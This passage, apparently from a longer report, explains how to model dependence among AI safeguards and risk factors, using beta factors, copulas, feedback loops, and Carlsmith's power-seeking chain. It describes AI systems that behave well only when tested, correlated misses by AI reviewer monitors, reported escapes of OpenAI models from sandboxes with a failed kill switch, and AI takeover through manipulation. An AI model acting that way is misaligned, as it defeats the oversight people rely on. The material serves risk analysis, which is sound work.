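Nuclear reactors have several copies of important safety equipment, such as cooling pumps, so that another can take over if one fails. But a single flood or maintenance mistake can disable them all. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) introduced the standard way to model this. It splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a shared cause that disables the whole group. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures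 that come from the shared cause.

Suppose that three safeguards on an AI system each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If they are independent, this happens 0.1% of the time. If β is 10%, the shared cause occurs 1% of the time (10% of 10%) and defeats all three. In the remaining 99% of cases, each safeguard must fail 9.09% of the time to bring its total to 10%. The chance that all three fail is then:

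1% + 99% × (9.09%)³ = 1.07%

So a cause behind only a tenth of each safeguard's failures makes joint failure nearly 11 times as likely.

| β | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

With a β of 10%, adding a fourth safeguard hardly reduces the risk, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would cut it from 1.07% to 0.57%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of barriers. It suggests that the two barriers use different technologies and power sources and monitor different physical quantities.

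Dependence instead lowers the risk if a single failure is enough to cause harm. The chance that at least one of the three safeguards fails is 27.1% if they are independent and 25.6% if β is 10%, because more of the failures coincide.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) reports that the beta factor is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. According to a report from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant models now use the more detailed alpha-factor model. This model has separate parameters for failures that affect exactly two components, exactly three, and so on, whereas in the beta-factor model a shared cause always disables the whole group.

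This limitation matters in one application to AI. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three AI models read official pages about chemicals and vote on which hazard statements applied. The models differed greatly in quality, so the researchers defined the shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures. Raising this fraction from zero to 100% increased their upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely failed. The bigger danger was that the two weaker models would be wrong together and outvote the best one, but this version of the beta factor can't represent a cause that only those two share.

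For AI safeguards, β may be much higher than 10%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested two AI reviewers that each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both reviewers missed 5.2% of those actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In a beta-factor model, those figures imply a β of about 46%. Three safeguards with that β, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail at once about 4.6% of the time.

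One reason to expect a high β is that an AI model that writes, defends and tests the same software can overlook the same flaw at every stage. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program and often failed in the same ways. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so a β measured today may be too low for later systems.

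### Giving the cause its own variable

A *common-cause node* is a variable for the shared cause, with an arrow to each variable it influences. In the running example, the race between companies is such a cause. The node identifies the cause, which the beta factor doesn't, so modellers can use it to work out which policy would remove the cause. They need the probability of the cause and the probability of each variable it influences, with and without the cause.

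Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system has learned to behave well only when it is being tested. If it has, each of three safeguards fails 55% of the time. If it hasn't, each fails 5% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall. Once we know whether the system is deceptive, the failures are independent, so we can multiply them within each case:

10% × (55%)³ + 90% × (5%)³ = 1.7%

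Forecasters can use this model to compare policies. A training method that reliably prevented the deception would leave each safeguard with a 5% failure rate and reduce the chance of joint failure to about 0.01%. Replacing one safeguard with another that fails 10% of the time, whether or not the system is deceptive, would reduce that chance to 0.33%. Even if the replacement failed 20% of the time, twice as often as the original, the chance of joint failure would be only 0.65%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others.

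An exploratory analysis made a start on identifying shared causes by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one share five of these conditions, including early deception by the AI system and dangerous generalisation from its training. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions is, so a modeller could use it to choose which causal links to include but would need another source for the probabilities.

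*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates how specific shared faults affect a panel of three AI reviewers judging unsafe tasks. The panel fails if at least two reviewers fail. The simulation switches on one fault at a time, such as a fault in the information the reviewers retrieve. The panel failed on at most 1.3% of tasks without a shared fault and on at least 82% with one. These are interventional probabilities, because the simulation imposes the fault. A forecast would also need to estimate how often such faults occur and how often a given policy would prevent them.

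A modeller who can't name the shared cause can still add an unnamed node and choose numbers that reproduce the dependence between the variables. That is fine for estimating the risk, but changing the unnamed node in the model doesn't correspond to any real policy.

### Correlating variables with a copula

Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for modelling dependence without assuming causation. A *copula* is a function that joins the separate distributions of several variables into a joint distribution. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, defines it with Sklar's theorem, which for two variables is:

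P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

The copula, C, combines the probability that X is at or below a given value with the probability that Y is at or below a given value to give the probability that both are. It multiplies the two probabilities if X and Y are independent, and takes the smaller one if X and Y always rise and fall together.

Modellers usually apply a copula by simulation. With a Gaussian copula, the computer draws two numbers from bell curves with a chosen correlation and converts each to a percentile. It then looks up the value at each percentile in the corresponding variable's distribution. After thousands of draws, each variable has the right distribution and the two are correlated. The modeller supplies the separate distributions, the type of copula, and the strength of the dependence. In the running example, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.44 gives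 the required 20 futures in 1,000 with both rapid progress and catastrophe.

A copula can't show what a policy would do. Suppose a policy halves the chance of rapid progress, from 20% to 10%. When AI changes one stage of a process, Perrier replaces that stage's distribution, or adjusts the copula if the correlation seems to have changed. Applied here, neither step alters the separate distribution for catastrophe, so its probability stays at 3.6%. This is correct if a race causes both, but if progress causes catastrophe, the probability should fall to 2.8%. The modeller has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that progress doesn't cause catastrophe. In Perrier's example of a delivery business, the total loss can still change because it is the sum of the losses at each stage. But if warehouse failures make deliveries worse, the modeller has to change the delivery distribution too.

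The choice of copula also matters, especially when many failures have to happen together. In the beta-factor model with a β of 10%, any given pair of the three safeguards fails together 1.8% of the time, and all three fail together 1.07% of the time. A Gaussian copula can match the figure for every pair, but then all three fail together only about 0.5% of the time. So even perfect data on pairs of safeguards would not be enough to determine how often all of them fail.

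### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Modellers who know only how often each safeguard fails can still calculate the highest and lowest possible risk, called the *Fréchet bounds*. The three safeguards can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the upper bound is 10%. The lower bound is zero, because the three failures might never coincide. If modellers assume that the safeguards are at least as likely to all fail together as they would be if they were independent, the range is 0.1% to 10%.

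This may be enough for some decisions, such as when a regulator tolerates a 15% risk. If the limit is 1%, someone has to study the dependence.

Bounds are less useful for comparing policies. If better engineering halves every safeguard's failure rate, the range changes from 0.1–10% to about 0.01–5%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the bounds alone whether the risk has fallen, because the engineering might have removed only the failures that never coincided.

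A calculated lower bound on safety can rise as the danger grows. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) bounds the chance that three layers of protection for an AI agent all work. Its guaranteed minimum is 77% if no two layers ever fail together, but 86% if each pair fails together 3% of the time. The paper warns that the actual risk also rises, because a single event might make all three layers fail. The 86% also looks too high for a guaranteed minimum. If every shared failure affects all three layers, the calculation counts the same failures in each pair's overlap, and the correct figure is 83%.

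A modeller can mix independence and full dependence by giving each a weight. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) does this for encryption systems that combine two methods. For the three safeguards, a 10% weight on full dependence gives a joint failure rate of 1.09%, almost the same as with a β of 10%. Trying several weights shows how strong the dependence would have to be to change a decision.

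### Dependence among forecasters

Experts' answers to different questions can also be correlated, whether or not the events are. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One expert gives each step a 90% chance, and another gives each a 10% chance. Both experts consider the steps independent. Averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 50% × 50% = 25%. Multiplying first gives 81% for one expert and 1% for the other, which average to 41%.

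Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and both consider the steps independent. Only one of them has the right general picture of AI, and we have no idea which. The steps are then dependent for us, because the first step happening would be evidence for the expert who expected it. We should become 90% confident in that expert and raise the probability of the second step from 50% to 82%. The chance of both steps is therefore 50% × 82% = 41%.

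The probability that both steps happen is 25% if an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the other, perhaps because one step is technical and the other political. It is also 25% if the experts differ only in their tendency to give high or low numbers and each step really has a 50% chance.

Experts who give a high probability for one step towards an AI catastrophe often give high probabilities for the others, so multiplying within each expert's answers before averaging is usually the better default. This requires each person's full set of answers, which a published list of averages doesn't provide. The difference between the two methods grows as a model multiplies more probabilities. With six steps instead of two, multiplying the averages would give 1.6%, while multiplying within each expert's answers would give 27%.

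Readers need to see the 81% and the 1% to know how much the experts disagree, because neither average shows this. Touzet and colleagues recommend a scheme for AI in which the most detailed reports contain a family of risk curves. Each curve shows how likely different amounts of harm are, and the spread between the curves shows how much the experts disagree.

The distinction between observing and intervening applies here too. If the first step happens without our involvement, we learn which expert to trust, and the probability of the second step rises to 82%. It stays at 50% if we bring about the first step ourselves, because we then learn nothing about the experts.

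Experts can also make the same mistakes, for instance because they have read the same papers. If their errors are similar in size and have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred experts is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

People who expect fast progress also expect high risk, but this does not show that fast progress causes risk. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 40% chance and catastrophe a 6% chance, while another gives them 10% and 1%. Each believes that the chance of catastrophe is the same however fast progress is. The expert who gives rapid progress a higher chance still gives catastrophe a higher chance too. A general belief that AI is a very powerful technology could explain both of that expert's answers.

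If a modeller gives these two experts equal weight and combines their forecasts, the risk of catastrophe is 5% with rapid progress and 3% without it. The gap comes entirely from the disagreement between the experts. A survey can avoid this effect by asking each person how likely a catastrophe is at each pace of progress and comparing the answers person by person. Any gap that remains reflects a dependence the experts believe in, though they may still attribute it to a common cause.

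## What if each variable influences the other?

In a *feedback loop*, two variables influence each other, so a change in either one eventually affects that same variable again. Some loops amplify changes. For example, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Other loops dampen changes, as when an AI accident makes a company more careful, which makes another accident less likely. A model that includes only one of the two influences can get the size of an effect wrong, and the correlation in data from a loop can even have the opposite sign from the effect being estimated.

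### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

A Bayesian network gives the probability of each combination of values by multiplying one number from each variable's table. These probabilities always add up to 100% if the arrows never form a cycle, but they may not if there is one.

Suppose an AI company has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a year if it works as usual, and a 10% chance if it restrains itself, for instance by pausing risky training. It has a 60% chance of restraining itself if there is an incident and a 10% chance if there isn't. Multiplying these gives:

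| | Restraint | No restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 10% × 60% = 6% | 20% × 40% = 8% |
| No incident | 90% × 10% = 9% | 80% × 90% = 72% |

The four results add up to 95%. Scaling them up to 100% doesn't help, because the chance of an incident given restraint would then be 40% (6 out of 15) instead of the 10% in the table.

The numbers contradict each other, like the students' answers about mercury deaths and a mercury law, because they are about events at different times. Earlier incidents cause restraint, which prevents later incidents.

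### Copying the variables by date

A *dynamic Bayesian network* has a separate copy of each variable for each period. This year's restraint affects this year's incidents, which affect next year's restraint. The arrows only run forward, so they never form a cycle, and the modeller can reuse the same four percentages every year.

If the company starts without restraint, the chance of an incident in the first year is 20%. The chance of restraint in the second year is 20% × 60% + 80% × 10% = 20%, so the chance of an incident that year is 20% × 10% + 80% × 20% = 18%. After that it stays at about 18%. An incident in one year lowers the chance of one in the next year to 14%, compared with 19% after a quiet year.

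Restraint prompted by an incident does little to prevent the first one. The chance of at least one incident over five years is 66%, compared with 67% for a company that never restrains itself. This loop therefore helps prevent a catastrophe only if smaller incidents come first and people respond to them.

The length of the periods affects how the two variables appear to be related. Suppose an analyst records only whether the company had an incident, and whether it showed restraint, at any time in the first two years. Incidents occur in 64% of the futures with restraint and 28% of those without. Restraint therefore appears to increase the risk, although it halves the risk in any year when it applies.

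### Incidents and restraint at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after an incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the second pause to another escape on 20 September. An internal research model had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and OpenAI's kill switch failed.

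Incidents were only one cause of restraint. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. More capable models are probably better at escaping, and they also give a company other reasons to slow down. Capability therefore contributes to both incidents and restraint, which are also directly linked.

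There is less evidence that restraint reduces incidents. A model can't escape from a training run that has stopped, but if the company later repeats the run unchanged, the pause has only postponed the danger. Any lasting benefit has to come from what the company changes during the pause. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

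These changes address what went wrong in September, so the mechanism is plausible. The size of its effect is unknown. The second escape came about a month after the first pause, but two pauses are too few to estimate how many incidents there would have been without them.

A modeller should therefore include the effects in both directions and try a wide range of strengths for the second. Time steps of a year would be too long, because OpenAI responded to the September escape within days.

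### Loops as simultaneous equations

If two variables settle quickly, a modeller can leave out the dates and write one equation for each:

X = aY + u

Y = bX + v

Here a is the effect of Y on X, b is the effect of X on Y, and u and v stand for everything else. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = (u + av) / (1 − ab).

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and something outside the loop pushes X up by 1. Y rises by 0.5, which raises X by another 0.25, which raises Y by another 0.125, and so on. X ends up 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 higher instead of 1. If b is −0.5, the loop partly cancels the push, and X ends up 0.8 higher.

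If a and b are positive and ab is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the last, so the variables don't settle at a stable value. This is easy to miss because the formula can still produce a number. For example, if a and b are both 1.5, the formula gives a drop of 0.8 in X for a push of 1, but X would actually rise without limit.

An intervention in Pearl's sense holds X at 1 whatever Y does, which removes Y's influence on X and raises Y by 0.5. Most policies are closer to a push, which initially raises X by 1 and then lets the two variables keep influencing each other, so that Y rises by 0.67 in total.

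Loops also distort estimates from past data. If u and v are independent and vary equally, and a and b are both 0.5, Y will appear to rise by 0.8 for each unit of X, although the true effect is 0.5. If b is −0.5 instead, the data will show no correlation at all, which could easily happen with incidents and restraint. To avoid this distortion, economists look for an outside event, called an *instrument*, that directly pushes only one variable. In the first example, a one-unit push to X alone raises Y by 0.67 and X by 1.33, and dividing Y's rise by X's gives the correct 0.5.

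*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) develops the general theory of causal models with loops. Unlike models without loops, which always have exactly one solution for given outside influences, these models may have none or several. For example, if each of two companies tests its AI systems thoroughly only when the other does, there is one solution where both test thoroughly and another where neither does, and the equations don't show how likely each is.

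An intervention can also turn a model with one solution into a model with none. As an invented example, suppose a one-unit rise in either AI capability or AI research raises the other by one unit, so that ab is 1. Each unit of capability also worsens a chip shortage, which lowers capability by half a unit. The shortage keeps the loop stable, and a push of 1 raises capability by 2. If a government removes the shortage, the equations no longer have a solution, so even a model that fitted the past perfectly would give no forecast for this policy.

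Bongers and colleagues mention that such a model can describe the equilibrium of a system that changes over time. This description suits markets that settle within weeks better than AI progress, which has not reached an equilibrium.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Research improves AI almost by definition, but the claim that AI capability affects the pace of research needs evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed investigation of this effect.

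Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, as METR tentatively estimates, the pace without AI help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The timing of the acceleration is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

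Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms normally provide half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they provide two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on roughly ten times.

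Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which seems to fit, but people judge their own speed-ups badly. Participants in METR's early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on how long tasks took them by 40 percentage points on average, as METR (2026) notes in a survey of AI use. Measured speed-ups can also be too low. In a later experiment with software developers, METR (2026) found that it was missing tasks for which AI would probably help most, so its measured speed-up was likely a lower bound.

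Cotra's figure also depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If Anthropic increased its researchers' compute in proportion to their productivity, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to do, labour would have to increase only two- to threefold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Evidence from Google seems to conflict with METR's conclusion. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said in an interview, reported in Chinese in 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, that the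 company's developers produced 30% more code in the four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon's launch and that the rate at which they had to undo changes fell by about a third.

These statements can all be true if research is getting harder. To see how, one can add AI help to Whitfill and colleagues' growth equation for algorithms, in which β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Let φ measure how much better algorithms speed up the search for more improvements. With A for the efficiency of the algorithms and E for experimental compute, as before, this gives:

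growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ − β) × E^λ

If compute for experiments stays constant and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next doublings take:

| φ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months |

AI may be helping in all three rows. In the middle row, its help exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so a company could see no acceleration and still call AI a major factor in its progress. AI may also have become more useful to Google between the two statements. In the last row, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Something the equation leaves out, such as the time experiments take, would have to prevent this.

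Evidence that AI speeds up research doesn't show which row is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributes it to reasoning models, which may have given progress a one-time boost.

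Forecasters have disagreed about this loop for some time. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. This meant a two-year period with as much progress in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

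When the superforecasters supposed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median rose to 18%. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. The superforecasters' increase may not reflect only the effect they expected AI to have on research, because AI reaching this level by 2027 would also be a sign that progress was already fast.

The loop may have been stronger than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A modeller should include the loop but give φ − β a range that includes both positive and negative values, because its sign matters far more than whether the current speed-up is 1.4 or 1.9 times.

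### Rivalry between developers

If one AI company speeds up, its rivals may speed up too, which puts more pressure on the first. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause hurts its competitive position and argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposes requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability.

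The two equations show why a rule that applies to both companies might achieve more than a rule that applies to one. Let X and Y be the companies' speeds, with a and b both 0.5. If a rule directly lowers only the first company's speed by 1, that company ends up 1.33 slower and its rival 0.67 slower. If the rule directly lowers both speeds by 1, each company ends up 2 slower, because neither has a fast rival to keep up with.

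This result depends on the sign of b. A rival might instead see the first company's pause as a chance to take the lead. With b at −0.5, the first company would end up 0.8 slower and the rival 0.4 faster.

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices, which supports a positive sign. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals may have forced Anthropic to move this fast, but AI help would have increased its pace even without them, and companies that share investors and chip suppliers could speed up together without reacting to each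 other.

OpenAI's September pause could almost serve as an instrument, because the escape happened at one company and had nothing to do with its rivals' plans. If the rivals then slowed down, b would appear positive. But news of the escape could also have frightened them into slowing down, even if OpenAI had never paused.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast depends on the risk it describes, and publishing the forecast can change that risk. OpenAI took precautions based on preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability. If the precautions work, the attacks it feared won't happen, and the warning may look mistaken.

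Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that reduce the risk by half a point. A forecast of 10% would be too high, because it would reduce the risk to 5%, while a forecast of 5% would be too low, because it would reduce the risk only to 7.5%. The forecast, f, that matches the resulting risk satisfies f = 10% − 0.5f, which gives about 6.7%.

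Sometimes the loop has no solution, meaning that no published forecast comes true. Suppose the risk is 10% unless governments act, and they will cut it to 4% only if the forecast is at least 8%. Any forecast of 8% or more then lowers the risk to 4%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 10%. The forecaster can still publish two numbers, 10% if governments don't act and 4% if they do. Both remain correct whatever governments decide, provided they are estimates of the effect of acting, not of what the decision to act would reveal about the risk.

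Anyone judging forecasters by their record has to allow for the effect forecasts have on outcomes. People whose warnings lead to precautions will seem too pessimistic, even if they were right about what would have happened without those precautions. Conversely, a forecast that a rival is about to build much better AI may start the race that makes it come true.

### Cross-impact matrices

Forecasters worked on events that influence each other long before Bayesian networks became common. Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward introduced the *cross-impact matrix* in 1968. Experts first give each event a starting probability. They then fill in a grid showing how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other. A computer picks an event at random, uses a random draw to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the remaining probabilities if it does. It repeats this until it has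 covered every event, then starts again. After many runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

The method handles loops by determining the variables in random order. Suppose the starting probabilities are 20% for an incident and 30% for restraint. An incident raises the probability of restraint to 60%, and restraint lowers the probability of an incident to 10%. In half the runs, the computer determines the incident first, which gives a 20% chance of an incident and a 36% chance of restraint. In the other half, it determines restraint first, which gives a 17% chance of an incident and a 30% chance of restraint. The averages are 18.5% for an incident and 33% for restraint.

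The answers about mercury are therefore acceptable here, even though they contradict each other as conditional probabilities. Each describes what happens if one event comes before the other, and only one applies in any run. But the results no longer match the experts' figures. Restraint occurs in 41% of the runs with an incident, not 60%, because in some of those runs the computer had already ruled out restraint.

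Choosing the order at random also makes half of the runs unrealistic if, for example, restraint at a company nearly always follows an incident. A dynamic Bayesian network would be better in that case. And if the experts' 20% estimate for an incident already accounts for the chance of restraint, the simulation counts the effect of restraint twice.

A more recent version by Ahti Salo and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, avoids the contradictions by treating the entries as descriptions of a single joint distribution. Each entry is a multiplier, the probability of two events occurring together divided by what that probability would be if the events were independent. For rapid progress and catastrophe in the running example, this is 2% / (20% × 3.6%) = 2.8. If either event occurs, the other is 2.8 times as likely.

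The multiplier is the same in both directions, so the matrix describes only dependence and can't predict the effect of a policy. The older method at least has experts judge the influence in each direction. Its main advantage is that it needs few judgements for a large set of events. Ten events require 90 entries, and experts only have to think about two events at a time. But it can't represent a danger that arises only when two events happen together, such as a powerful model whose kill switch fails.

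### When one arrow is enough

A one-way model includes the effect of X on Y but ignores the return influence. After a push of 1, it predicts that X rises by 1, but X actually rises by 1 / (1 − ab). The prediction is too low by a fraction ab of the true effect, so the error is small when ab is small, even if the return influence is fairly strong. If ab is negative, the model overstates the effect instead.

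The loop's effect also depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose the return influence builds up gradually and takes τ years to complete about two thirds of its response. Over a forecast of T years, where T is much shorter than τ, only about T/τ of the response occurs, so the loop adds roughly ab × T/τ times the original push. If ab is 0.5 and τ is five years, a forecast that ignores the loop misses an added effect equal to about a tenth of the original push over one year and more than six tenths over ten years. With the same τ, a loop with ab at 1.2 would eventually grow without limit, but it adds only about a quarter of the original push in the first year.

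AI progress has both fast and slow feedback loops. Companies can use a new model for research before they release it, so the model can begin to influence further progress within weeks. A forecast of AI capability in 2030 has to include this loop. The loop through revenue is probably slower. Todd reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This growth gives them more money for compute, but Pichai, in the interview that 龙 reports, described securing compute for 2027 as extremely difficult. A forecast for the next six months could reasonably take compute as given.

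A return influence that is too weak to matter in the forecast can still distort the estimates that go into it. Suppose a and b are both 0.1. Ignoring the return influence then understates the effect by only 1%. But if the modeller estimates b from past data in which u and v varied equally, the result will be about 0.2, twice the true value. If b came from an experiment instead, a one-way arrow would be almost exactly right.

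## How have published AI risk models chosen their links?

The links in most published models of AI risk are conditional probabilities. The modellers usually chose them by reading the literature and consulting experts, not by working out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. Some modellers say that their links need not be causal. Such models can still be useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, but they are much less useful for working out how to prevent one.

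### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger of power-seeking AI systems. The report concerns *APS systems*, which have advanced capabilities, can plan, and are aware of their strategic situation. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

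| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
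| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. This multiplication is valid for any events in any order, so the links don't have to be causal for the result to be right. Some steps do influence later ones, since nobody can deploy a system that is impossible to build. But affordable computing power doesn't make alignment hard, so the link from step 1 to step 3 is not causal.

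If a treaty halved the chance of strong incentives, from 80% to 40%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the risk would also halve, to 2.6%. But the treaty might deter careful developers and not careless ones. If that raised the probability of step 4 from 65% to 85%, the risk would be 3.4%. We can't tell from Carlsmith's numbers which answer is right, because he estimated them for the futures he expects, not for one in which someone imposes a treaty.

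In 2023 a team of modellers turned the chain into an interactive model in a program called Analytica. Users set their own probability for each step with a slider and can compare their result with those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% risk, but the reviewers' results differ widely. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into steps, a disagreement that the sliders can't represent.

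The team also held a workshop on the model, where participants found that the later steps combine very different scenarios. Under step 3, alignment is hard, but careful developers could still have aligned systems while reckless ones have misaligned systems. An expert estimating step 4 therefore has to average over futures where aligned AI helps with defence, where early accidents have already led to a strong response, or where a misaligned system takes over too fast for anyone to react. Some takeovers also don't fit the steps well. For example, an AI system that gains power quietly, through manipulation or legal means, may never cause $1 trillion in visible damage.

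This averaging is easy to get wrong. As an invented example, suppose alignment is hard and there is an even chance that aligned systems are available for defence. With them, step 4 has a 10% chance, and step 5 has a 10% chance if step 4 happens. Without them, those chances are 90% and 70%. Step 4 then happens in half of all cases, and 90% of those cases have no aligned systems for defence, so the chance of step 5 given step 4 is 64%. The chance of both steps is 32%. An expert who gave equal weight to 10% and 70% would put step 5 at only 40% and both steps at 20%.

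Defence is a common cause of these two steps, so a modeller could give it its own variable. Several workshop participants similarly suggested splitting step 3 into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

### Is safety or catastrophe the default?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to arguments that describe catastrophe as the result of a chain of steps that must all happen. These arguments treat safety as the default, because humanity is safe if any single step fails. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and that several things have to go right to avoid it. He argues that many groups are trying to build very capable AI and any of them could cause the catastrophe. To prevent it, someone has to build an aligned system first and quickly use it to end the danger from the others.

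The choice between modeling the steps to catastrophe and the steps to survival matters most to people who are unsure of the individual steps. A forecaster with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance. With six steps, the risk of catastrophe is then 1.6% if catastrophe requires all of them and 98.4% if survival does.

Either chain would give the correct answer if its list were complete and its probabilities were right. But Carlsmith's chain omits catastrophes that bypass one of his steps, which makes its estimate too low. Soares's list omits unplanned ways of surviving, which makes the risk look too high. Critics of Soares's view point out that humanity has never dealt with earlier threats by first securing a complete plan for safety, and has usually got by through improvising.

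The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism, but that simply reversing it would also be a mistake. The Analytica team suggests comparing both kinds of model in detail. It also suggests a shorter chain, with steps for when people build the dangerous systems, whether alignment is hard, and whether a misaligned system takes over. A single estimate for takeover can include many routes, and splitting it into three steps may exclude some of them.

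The team's work also shows that a chain's structure can mislead people about the effect of uncertainty. When the team replaced Carlsmith's estimate for each step with a range of possible values and widened those ranges, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The average risk, which is the right figure for the probability of catastrophe, hardly changed, because a few very high results balanced the many low ones. A reader who looked only at the median could wrongly conclude that more uncertainty means less risk. In a model where survival requires several steps, the same change would raise the median risk. The calculation treats errors in the six estimates as independent, although the team thinks they probably aren't, so the average may be too low.

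### Froolow's race

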